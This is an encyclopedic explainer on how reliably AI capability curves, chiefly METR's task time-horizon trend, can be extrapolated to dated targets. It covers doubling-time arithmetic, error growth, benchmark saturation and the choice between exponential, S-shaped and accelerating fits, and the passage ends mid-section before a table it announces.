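# The reliability of extrapolating capability curves to specific targets when benchmarks saturate

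## Capability curves, benchmarks and dated targets

Extrapolating a capability curve is a method of technology forecasting. A capability curve plots the best measured performance of a technology against time, such as the number of transistors per chip or the share of exam questions that the best AI system answers correctly. The forecaster fits a growth rate to the points, assumes that growth will continue at that rate, and reads off the date at which the curve will reach a target level of performance. Companies and governments widely use technology forecasts, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), and extrapolation is one of the simplest ways to produce one.

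The most famous capability curve is Moore's law, named after Intel cofounder Gordon Moore. For decades, chipmakers roughly doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The best-known capability curve in AI is a chart from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. In April 2026, The Indian Express described the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

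### The arithmetic of a date

Take an invented machine whose output, in some unit, stands at 1 today and doubles every year. When will it reach 32? It passes 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the way, so it needs five doublings, and at one doubling a year the date is five years off. In general:

number of doublings = log₂(target ÷ current level)

date = today + number of doublings × doubling time

The base-2 logarithm, log₂, is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to a given number, and it need not be whole. A target 20 times the current level is about 4.3 doublings away, or roughly four years and four months for this machine.

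The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double. The quantity grows by the same factor in every equal period, so it appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same amount. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year has a doubling time of 1 ÷ log₂(g) years.

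Forecasters also use the formula in reverse, choosing a date and solving for the capability level. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fits a doubling time of about seven months to AI capabilities and projects systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4 by 2030. That increase is about 12.3 doublings, which at seven months each would take 86 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the spring of 2030. The paper adds that it is not yet known whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

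The formula takes the logarithm of the target but multiplies by the doubling time, so errors in the two inputs affect the forecast very differently. If the invented machine needs to reach 64 instead of 32, the forecast slips by only one year. This is a strength of the method, because on a fast exponential even a rather vague target gives a fairly definite date. The forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time, and the error grows with the distance to the target. If the doubling time is 15 months instead of 12, the same five doublings take six years and three months instead of five years. Over 12 doublings, a one-month error in the doubling time moves the date by a year.

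Real data scatter around the fitted line, so a careful forecaster also gives ranges. A confidence interval is a range for a quantity estimated from the data, such as the doubling time or the height of the fitted line in a given year. The method used to calculate it should capture the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. It has to be wider than the line's confidence interval because individual machines will differ from the line even if the line is right. Suppose the fitted line for the invented machine passes through 32 in year five, with a confidence interval from 28 to 37. The prediction interval for the best machine on sale that year might run from 20 to 50, and someone planning around a particular machine needs this wider range.

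A forecaster can also test the method with a hindcast, which is a forecast made with only the data available at some past date and then compared with what followed. For the invented machine, that means fitting a curve to the readings up to year three, forecasting year five, and only then looking at the year-five reading. Investors call much the same exercise backtesting. The test works only if the forecaster keeps later knowledge out of it, including out of the choice of curve. Somebody who tries enough curves on old data will find one that would have worked well, but that gives no particular reason to expect it to predict future readings.

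### Benchmarks and their units

The points on an AI capability curve come from benchmarks, because nobody can count an AI system's capability the way engineers count transistors. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or a fixed measuring procedure, used to compare systems.

Most AI benchmarks report a percentage, which is awkward to extrapolate because it cannot exceed 100%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) traces scores on MMLU, a quiz on subjects from genetics to international law on which random guessing earns 25%. The best system scored 43.9% when the test appeared in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, nearly double, and doubling again would require an impossible 173%. The practical limit is below 100%, since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a system can hardly score above 93% legitimately. GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1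 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which companies largely stopped reporting the score.

By then MMLU was saturated, meaning that systems scored so close to the maximum that their scores no longer showed which were better. Researchers usually respond by writing a harder test, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that a series of short-lived tests can't show a long-term trend.

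METR addressed benchmark saturation by using a unit with no built-in maximum. Its staff time skilled professionals on a large set of software tasks, from trivial to very long, and run AI systems on the same tasks. For each system they fit a curve p(t), the probability of success on tasks that take a person time t, in the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The system's 50% time horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.5. (METR also publishes an 80% version.) GPT-4's 50% horizon is about four minutes. Lee calculates that the horizon grew by a factor of 5,400 from GPT-2, at two seconds, to GPT-5, at about three hours. That is more than twelve doublings, which no percentage score could have shown.

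According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

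### Two reasons for a curve to flatten

Exponential growth rarely lasts. The chapter *Growth Models* in the textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology* describes an S-curve as the more common pattern: growth starts slowly, becomes rapid and almost exponential, then levels off towards a ceiling. The chapter treats Moore's law as an important exception so far. In the logistic curve, the usual example of an S-curve, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling. The rate has halved by the time the curve reaches half its ceiling, but at a tenth of the ceiling it is still nine tenths of its initial value, and a forecaster would have trouble telling the curve from an exponential.

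But a flat stretch on a chart does not necessarily mean that the technology has reached a ceiling. We can extend the earlier example of the invented machine, which had readings of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in years zero to three, by adding readings of 8 for years four and five.

The gauge may saturate at 8, meaning that it cannot show anything higher. In that case the machine reaches 32 in year five, as the formula predicted, and anyone who trusts the gauge wrongly believes that progress ended two years earlier. Or the gauge may be accurate and the machine may have run into a technological limit, a physical or economic barrier that slows the technology itself. Then the true level in year five is 8, and a forecaster who still relies on the doubling fitted in year three is too high by a factor of four. The six readings are identical in the two cases. People who mistake saturation for a limit stop preparing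 for advances that are still coming, while the opposite mistake leads them to believe in hidden progress that does not exist.

A flat stretch in a curve can't show whether the systems have stopped improving or the benchmark has saturated, so other evidence is needed. Sometimes the unit of measurement is enough to tell. Processor clock speed, which stopped rising quickly in the 2000s, is measured in cycles per second, a scale with no maximum, so the flattening must come from the chips. For a percentage score, the natural check is a harder test. One such test showed that systems were still improving after MMLU had saturated. While the leading systems scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a more difficult successor released in early 2025, rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in little more than a year, by Lee's figures.

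*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the paper uses the term "stagnation", which can result from a shared weakness of current systems, noise, or faults in the test. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, OpenAI found that many of the tasks that systems often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. Such faults could make scores level off well below 100% even if the systems could solve the tasks.

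Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they studied. Their index depends only on how close together the top five scores are relative to the noise, and it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. It can therefore count a benchmark as saturated when systems have only stalled below the true ceiling. They acknowledge this, and add that good estimates of noise and of the true ceiling are seldom available. As a result, it is often uncertain whether scores have flattened because systems have reached the ceiling or because progress has stalled.

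A time-horizon chart has no maximum score, so saturation makes its estimates less precise instead of flattening the curve. In February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 began to solve some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR's account of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still concludes that capabilities are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

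### The claims inside a dated projection

Anyone who predicts that "the machine will reach 32 in five years" is making at least four claims, and any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

Extrapolating a capability curve assumes that the data measure the right thing. For transistors, this is nearly a matter of counting. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement of a physical quantity, and its usefulness depends on how closely the time a task takes a person tracks its difficulty for an AI system. Ordinary test scores raise the same issue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, includes among the known problems that test questions can appear in a system's training data, which raises the score without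 a matching gain in ability.

The forecaster also claims that the fitted rate is accurate, which depends on the noise in each point and on which points are fitted. Sarma and colleagues give an example of how much the choice of points matters. If the long-run trend in time horizons holds, AI agents could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s, but on the faster recent trend they could do so as early as late 2026 or early 2027.

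Extrapolation also depends on the curve keeping its shape. Sarma and colleagues note that it assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. More data of the same kind do not remove this assumption, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle shows. Something is "grue" if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or is first examined later and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, five years of readings fit "doubles every year" and "doubles every year until year six, then stops" equally well. A forecaster who prefers the plain doubling needs a reason from outside the readings, such as knowledge of what drives the growth.

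The last claim is that reaching the score means reaching the target, which is usually the ability to do a certain job. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies Goodman's puzzle to this claim. A system's correct answers on a law test fit the label "general legal reasoning", but they fit "answering questions about a supplied text" just as well. The two labels imply different results only on research that requires finding current law and comparing sources. METR's 2025 paper on time horizons states explicitly that its forecast depends on this step. It projected that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, but the projection begins with the condition "If these results generalize to real-world software tasks". According to Second Thoughts, many readers overlooked this condition and took the paper to forecast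 machines that could replace most workers.

Supporting each claim separately is not enough to support the date. Reynolds's main point is that two well-supported inferences can be combined only if the conclusion of the first and the premise of the second concern the same system, kind of task, conditions and measure of success. A benchmark study of a bare AI model and a field study of memos that lawyers have checked may both be sound, and both may be about "legal work", but this does not mean that one supplies a premise for the other. In his real example, vendors of legal research software advertised their products as free of invented content because of how they had built them. Researchers later tested such tools and found invented content on more than 17% of queries.

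## From a doubling-time fit to a date

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon and used it to forecast when AI systems would complete software tasks that take a person a month. Kwa, West and colleagues published their code, and several outsiders have since redone parts of the analysis. The forecast depends on two fits. The first converts each AI model's test results into a horizon, and the second is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons.

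### From test results to a horizon

The original suite contained 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Another seven were research engineering problems that take eight hours each. None was short enough for the oldest models, so METR's staff wrote 66 single-step tasks that take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Without them, GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have had no measurable horizon, because both failed every task longer than a minute.

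Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of its successful times, an average that suits quantities that differ by multiples. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had no successful attempt and estimated the length themselves.

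Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

As before, p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The fit estimates h and β. h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Because the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, it also implies a success rate of about 20% on four-hour tasks.

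The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't follow the easy and the hard tasks separately. As a result, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails (METR, 2026). The fit also treats all attempts as independent evidence, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian call "certainly wrong". Many tasks are close variants of each other, and a model that can make a small crossword can probably make a slightly larger one. Kwa and colleagues therefore give each task in a family of n variants a weight of 1/√n. Nguyen and Fithian add that the success curves may be right even though the independence assumption is wrong.

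### The line through the horizons

For the second fit, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the date the developer announced the model. They fitted a line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The horizon estimates do not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

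The data ran from 2019 to early 2025 and covered about a dozen leading models (the paper's count is 13 in one place and 11 in another). The horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The fitted line accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the log horizons (R² ≥ 0.96).

Individual horizons are much less certain than the slope. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI models, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones will raise all the models' horizons together. This barely changes the slope.

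The target was a horizon of 167 hours, one month of working time. Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because a month is long enough to write a large application, and partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. Their central estimate for reaching it was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. If growth followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, they estimated a 50% chance of reaching it in 2027 or early 2028.

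These intervals come from rerunning the analysis thousands of times, each time resampling the tasks, attempts and models and adding noise to the human times. They therefore describe uncertainty about the past trend. They leave out future changes in the growth rate and differences between test tasks and real work, which according to the paper account for most of the uncertainty.

### Solving for the date

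Write the fitted line as log₂ h = a + bt, where t is the date in years. The slope b is then the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time is 1/b. Setting h equal to the target H and solving for t gives:

date = (log₂ H − a) ÷ b

Suppose the horizon was one hour in February 2025, close to the measurement for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A target of 167 hours is then log₂ 167, or about 7.4, doublings away. At seven months per doubling, reaching it takes about 52 months, until June 2029. At four months per doubling, it takes about 30 months, until August 2027.

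Each month of error in the doubling time moves the date by 7.4 months, while a factor-of-two error in the starting level moves it by only one doubling time. Kwa and colleagues make the same comparison starting from OpenAI's o1, whose 39-minute horizon was eight doublings below the one-month target. A doubling time twice as long would delay the target by 4.8 years, while halving o1's horizon would delay it by 0.6 years.

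June 2029 is a few months earlier than the paper's central estimate, even though the doubling time is nearly the same, because the two forecasts have different starting points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 were both above the long-run line. A forecaster who starts from the latest model assumes that its lead over the line is permanent, while one who starts from the line assumes that the lead is noise. Having only two models above the line gave little basis for choosing between these assumptions.

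### How the error grows

A least-squares line always passes through the average date and the average log horizon of its data. Call the average date t̄. An error in the average log horizon shifts the whole line, and an error in the slope tilts the line around t̄, which matters more the further away the target is. Adding the two effects gives the approximate variance of the date:

Var(date) ≈ (σ² ÷ b²) × [1/n + (date − t̄)² ÷ S]

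Here n is the number of models, and σ is the typical scatter of the points around the line, in doublings. S is the sum of the squared distances of the release dates from t̄, so it is large when the data cover many years. The second term in the brackets grows with the square of the distance from the centre of the data. Far from the data this term dominates, so the standard error (the square root of the variance) becomes roughly proportional to that distance.

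For the 2025 chart, assuming eleven models, t̄ falls roughly in the spring of 2023 and S is about 40 squared years. An R² of 0.96 implies a scatter of about 0.7 doublings, or about five months at the fitted rate. The standard error of the crossing date is then about a month and a half for a level that the line crosses in 2023, five months for one it crosses in late 2029, and ten months for one it crosses in 2036. An 80% range for the late 2029 date would be about 14 months wide. The paper's interval is about two years wide because it also allows for the choice of tasks and for noise in the human times.

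The formula above applies to the date at which the fitted line crosses the target. A prediction interval for the date at which a typical new model reaches it needs an extra 1 inside the brackets, which raises the standard error for late 2029 from about five months to about seven. The formula also assumes that the slope is many standard errors away from zero. If it isn't, the late end of the range extends much further than the early end, because dividing by a slope near zero gives a date very far in the future.

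GPT-2 and GPT-3 account for about two thirds of S, so much of the slope's precision comes from two old models whose horizons depend on tasks lasting a few seconds.

They also help explain the high R². A series that rises through ten doublings has a high R² even if the points scatter quite widely, because the scatter is small compared with the total rise. If the slope and scatter were the same but the series covered only six models released within a year, R² would drop to about 0.5, even though the quality of the trend had not changed.

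A high R² also doesn't show what will happen after the last data point. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an online reanalysis, fits four statistical models to METR's data about equally well, but the models give very different forecasts.

Predicting data that the fit has not used is a harder test. Kwa and colleagues did this in reverse. They fitted a line to the results of models from 2023 onwards, using only the longer tasks, and extended it back to 2019. The doubling time was 191 days, close to the 212 days for the whole period. In a later version of the paper, which includes OpenAI's o3, the figures are 172 and 207 days, a wider gap but still within the margin of error. This is decent evidence that growth had been fairly steady up to then. To find out how well such a line predicts later models, a forecaster needs to fit it to earlier models and compare its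 predictions with the later results.

### Which years to fit

The years chosen for the fit can shift the projected date by more than the calculated error. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, August 2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table applies several such rates to the one-hour horizon of February 2025.

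| Period fitted | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | 212 days | June 2029 |
| 2024 (Redwood Research) | 185 days | November 2028 |
| January to August 2025 (Redwood Research) | 135 days | November 2027 |
| 2024 (Kwa and colleagues) | 104 days | April 2027 |

Two of the rows describe the same year, but their dates are 19 months apart. The horizons that Kwa and colleagues list show how easily the choice of starting model can cause such a gap. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes in March 2024, and o1 had one of 39 minutes in December, which gives a doubling time of 106 days. Starting instead from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which had already reached 8.6 minutes, gives 180 days.

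Short windows generally give less precise slopes. For the six models of 2024 and early 2025, S is less than one squared year instead of about 40, so with the same scatter the standard error of the slope is about seven times as large. An early fit to 2024 models gave a doubling time of about three months, but Kwa and colleagues wrote that any extrapolation from it "would not be robust". The argument for a short window is that the causes of growth may have changed. AI companies had begun to train models much more heavily to act as agents, and a line that starts in 2019 averages growth from before and after that change.

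Even a real acceleration may not last. Greenblatt thought the fast rate of 2025 could reflect a one-time jump when o3 came out, with growth closer to the historical average afterwards. His figures count o3 as a 2025 model because OpenAI released it that April. OpenAI had announced it in December 2024, so dating models by announcement would move the jump into 2024.

He settled on a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years or so. At that rate, models would take four years to reach 80% success on month-long tasks, and he wrote that he did not feel very confident extrapolating that far. He expected growth in computing power to start slowing towards the end of that period, and thought that horizons might by then be growing faster than exponentially.

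The time-horizon scale may also have made progress in 2024 look fast. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For most of 2024, the leading models' horizons were moving through the easier range.

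This can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast after models had left that stretch. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon gives about three hours in early February 2026 with seven-month doublings, and about ten with 104-day doublings. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month, using a later version of the suite. The estimate's confidence interval is wide but excludes three hours. The 104-day fit therefore came closest, although Kwa and colleagues trusted it least. They still had good reason to distrust it, because they could not have known from half a dozen points in one year whether the pace would last.

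### Which models to plot

A forecast about the first system to reach a target calls for a line through the leading models, since a weaker model released in the same month has no bearing on it. A common rule is to plot a model only if it beats every earlier one. (The 2025 chart was a little looser: Claude 3 Opus is on it.)

The rule selects readings that are too high on average, because a model is more likely to set a record when its measurement error is positive. This bias grows with the number of models tested. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. If testers measure one model in the first year but plot the best of ten equally good models in the last, the expected error rises from zero to about +0.8 doublings. Over six years of seven-month doublings, this would make growth look around 7% too fast. Over a single year, the overestimate could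 be much larger.

Because a record can never go down, the plotted points tend to scatter less than the readings they come from, and an interval calculated from that scatter will be too narrow.

The chart will also show a capability level arriving late if the first model to reach it was not tested. METR warns that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, and in the summer of 2026 it had none for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

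The models that do appear are often closely related. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is on the 2025 chart in two versions, and models from one company generally share training data and methods. If one lies above the line, the others probably will too, so a dozen related models provide less information than a dozen unrelated ones. As a rough guide, when models come in families of m and the errors within a family have correlation ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For twelve models in four families of three, with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2 and the interval should be about 40% wider. Resampling the models one at a time treats them as unrelated, so it leaves out this increase. Errors that accumulate from year to year would widen the interval further.

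### Errors in the human times

The fits treat the human time for each task as exactly known, but many of these times come from only a few attempts, and some are guesses. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the times in the enlarged suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January are expert estimates rather than averages of successful attempts.

In November, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through both fits in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were, as a group, faster or slower than they should be by about as much as one person typically differs from another.

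The two results are consistent because multiplying every human time by 2.3 adds the same 1.2 doublings to every log horizon, which shifts the line without changing its slope. Over the 7.4 doublings to a one-month horizon, a 10% error in a seven-month doubling time moves the date by about five months, while a factor of 2.3 in the level moves it by more than eight. For targets more than 12 doublings away, the same 10% error moves the date more than the error in the level does, even though the doubling time is the more stable quantity.

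METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed. On the longer tasks in the original suite, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. The people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded, so the recorded times are probably too short. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. At seven months per doubling, a fixed target would then be reached roughly three or four months earlier.

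Errors that differ between short and long tasks, or between old and new models, are more troublesome because they change the slope of the fitted line. A research note by METR (2026) describes one such error, caused by the fitting method. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

Kwa and colleagues found a larger distortion in the trend's slope when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators estimated the task lengths. Four tasks that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the easy tasks' times lowers the horizons of weak models most. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 1.2 minutes, compared with 8.6 minutes on METR's own tasks, while o1's horizon was slightly higher than on METR's tasks. The doubling time fell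 to about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out a similar bias in METR's main data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks. Recent horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the fitted one. ErnestScribbler has asked for the unpublished METR data needed to test this.

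## Exponential, S-shaped and accelerating curves

The error calculations so far are based on exponential growth, with the logarithms of the horizons scattered around a straight line. If the line bends, a more precise slope will not correct the predicted date. Early measurements are little help in predicting a bend, because an S-curve far below its ceiling looks almost exactly like an exponential.

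### The first half of an S-curve

The formula for a logistic curve with ceiling L is

x = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint, the date at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve nearly coincides with the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). At the moment when the logistic curve stands at x, that exponential stands at

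x ÷ (1 − x/L)

The exponential is 11% higher than the logistic curve when the logistic curve is at a tenth of its ceiling, twice as high at half the ceiling, and ten times as high at nine tenths. With an initial doubling time of four months, the logistic curve takes about 13 months to climb from a tenth of its ceiling to half, and about 13 more to reach nine tenths. An exponential forecast therefore goes from 11% too high to ten times too high in a little over two years.

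Noise in the data hides most of the early signs that growth is following a logistic curve rather than an exponential one. The points on METR's 2025 chart scatter around their trend line by about 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6. The gap between the two curves reaches that size only when the logistic curve is at 38% of its ceiling. With a doubling time of four months, that is less than three months before the logistic curve's midpoint.

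Early readings don't show how high the ceiling is either. If the ceiling is twice as high and the midpoint comes one doubling time later, the early part of the curve stays the same. A ceiling a thousand times higher delays the midpoint by only ten doubling times, or 40 months in this example.

How much the choice between an exponential and a logistic curve affects a dated forecast depends on how close the target is to the ceiling. A logistic curve with ceiling L reaches a target H later than the matching exponential does, by log₂(1 ÷ (1 − H/L)) doublings. The delay is 0.15 doublings for a target at a tenth of the ceiling, or less than three weeks if each doubling takes four months. It rises to one doubling at half the ceiling and 3.3 doublings at nine tenths, and the logistic curve never reaches a target above the ceiling. A forecaster who has good reason to place the ceiling far above the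 target can therefore ignore the S-curve.

Debecker and Modis, in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), used simulation to study how much of an S-curve a forecaster needs to see before a fit can locate the ceiling. They generated data from known logistic curves, varied the noise and the length of the history, fitted about 35,000 curves, and tabulated the uncertainty in the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint. Their rule of thumb assumes that the data cover at least half of the curve's range and that each point is accurate to better than 10%.

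AI time horizons are measured much less accurately than that. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A forecaster also can't check the other condition, that the data cover half the range, without knowing the ceiling, which the fit is supposed to find. The rule suits a market whose size is roughly known from other sources, or a curve that has visibly begun to flatten.

### A plateau fitted to METR's chart

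Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the time horizon and reported that its midpoint lay far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead estimated a midpoint of June 6, 2025, eight months before they posted the paper. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025, by minimizing the squared error in the horizon itself.

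Because data alone can't settle the matter, they also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their view, the growth on METR's chart comes from two technologies. The first is the base model, which developers improve with more data, larger networks and ordinary fine-tuning. The second is reasoning, the trained habit of working through a problem at length before answering, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. Ge and colleagues multiply the two:

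horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each depend on a model's release date, and the reasoning term is zero for non-reasoning models. When both terms follow logistic curves, the fitted midpoints are November 21, 2024 for base ability and June 6, 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

A theorem in the paper shows how a product of S-curves can look like an exponential. The product is of k logistic curves with ceilings of 1 and midpoints at α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2. Before time zero, all k curves are growing exponentially, so the product grows like e^(kx). The curves then level off one after another, each reducing the growth rate by 1, so with four curves the rate falls in steps from 4 to 0. After the last midpoint, the product lies between 1/4 and 1, and growth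 is essentially over.

On a logarithmic chart, the product in the theorem bends downward throughout the middle period. METR's chart has no such bend and, if anything, steepens after 2023. The equation that Ge and colleagues fit to the data is more flexible. Its reasoning term multiplies the horizon by 1 at first and by more later, so a new technology can raise the growth rate again when it arrives. The equation fits their explanation better than the theorem does, but its flexibility also means the theorem does not prove much about it.

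The paper compares its curves by their mean squared error on the horizons. If the horizons are measured in minutes, the square root of the mean squared error gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit minimizes or matches | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Errors in the horizon | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, logistic | Success rates on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
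| METR's exponential | Errors in the log horizon | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, flexible spline | Success rates on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, exponential | Success rates on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single logistic curve ranks first by a wide margin, but it is the only curve that was fitted to the measure used to rank them. The exponential version of the two-part model, in the last row, becomes a plain exponential like METR's when γ₂ is close to zero. Under the same fitting rule it could hardly do worse than METR's curve, yet its error is eight times as large. Much of the spread in the table must therefore come from the fitting rules rather than the shapes of the curves.

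Squared error on the raw scale also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 10% adds 256 to the sum of squares. Missing GPT-4's four minutes by a factor of two adds at most 16, and the same proportional miss for GPT-2's two seconds adds about a thousandth. The logistic fit can therefore be proportionally far off for early models with little effect on the total error, and it evidently is. A logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025 that passes near o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 puts GPT-4 at well under a minute, a miss of two doublings or more on METR's logarithmic scale, where every model counts equally. This difference in weighting probably explains much of the disagreement with Kwa and colleagues about the midpoint.

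The comparison also favors the logistic curve because an exponential is the limiting case of a logistic curve with a very high ceiling. Under equal conditions, the logistic curve can therefore always fit old data at least as well, and only new data can show whether its extra parameter captures a real pattern. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested all the curves on the data used to fit them, and that the different fitting rules make the comparison unfair. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

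The plateau predicted by the single logistic curve had failed by the end of the month in which the paper appeared. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which in this case was early June 2025. Interpolating between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February and GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August gives about an hour and three quarters for that date, which implies a ceiling of about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That estimate was very imprecise, and a single model can exceed a plateau by luck. But GPT-5.2 then reached about six hours, going by Lee's comparison with Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 itself reached about 12. Even the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, five hours, is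 above the ceiling.

The two-part model held up longer, since it predicted no slowdown before the summer of 2026. But its forecast for early 2026 was close to METR's seven-month line, and Opus 4.6 was well above both. The model is also hard to refute, because Ge and colleagues say that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, and a defender can always attribute continued growth to one. Their paper does show that a good fit to METR's chart through 2025 was not enough to rule out a plateau. The exponential happened to predict later results better, although its forecasts were also too low.

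### Curves that steepen

A curve can also rise faster than an exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times are 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 40 months. In a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the last. Taken literally, both formulas give an infinite value on a definite date. Some limit has to apply before then, but the formulas can't be used to predict where.

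Early data are as poor at distinguishing an accelerating curve from a plain exponential as they are at distinguishing an S-curve from one. The first three doublings in the example take 10.8 months, compared with 12 for a plain exponential, and ordinary scatter easily hides a difference of five weeks. The choice of shape matters more for distant targets. The table starts each curve at 12 hours, the estimate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an initial doubling time of about four months.

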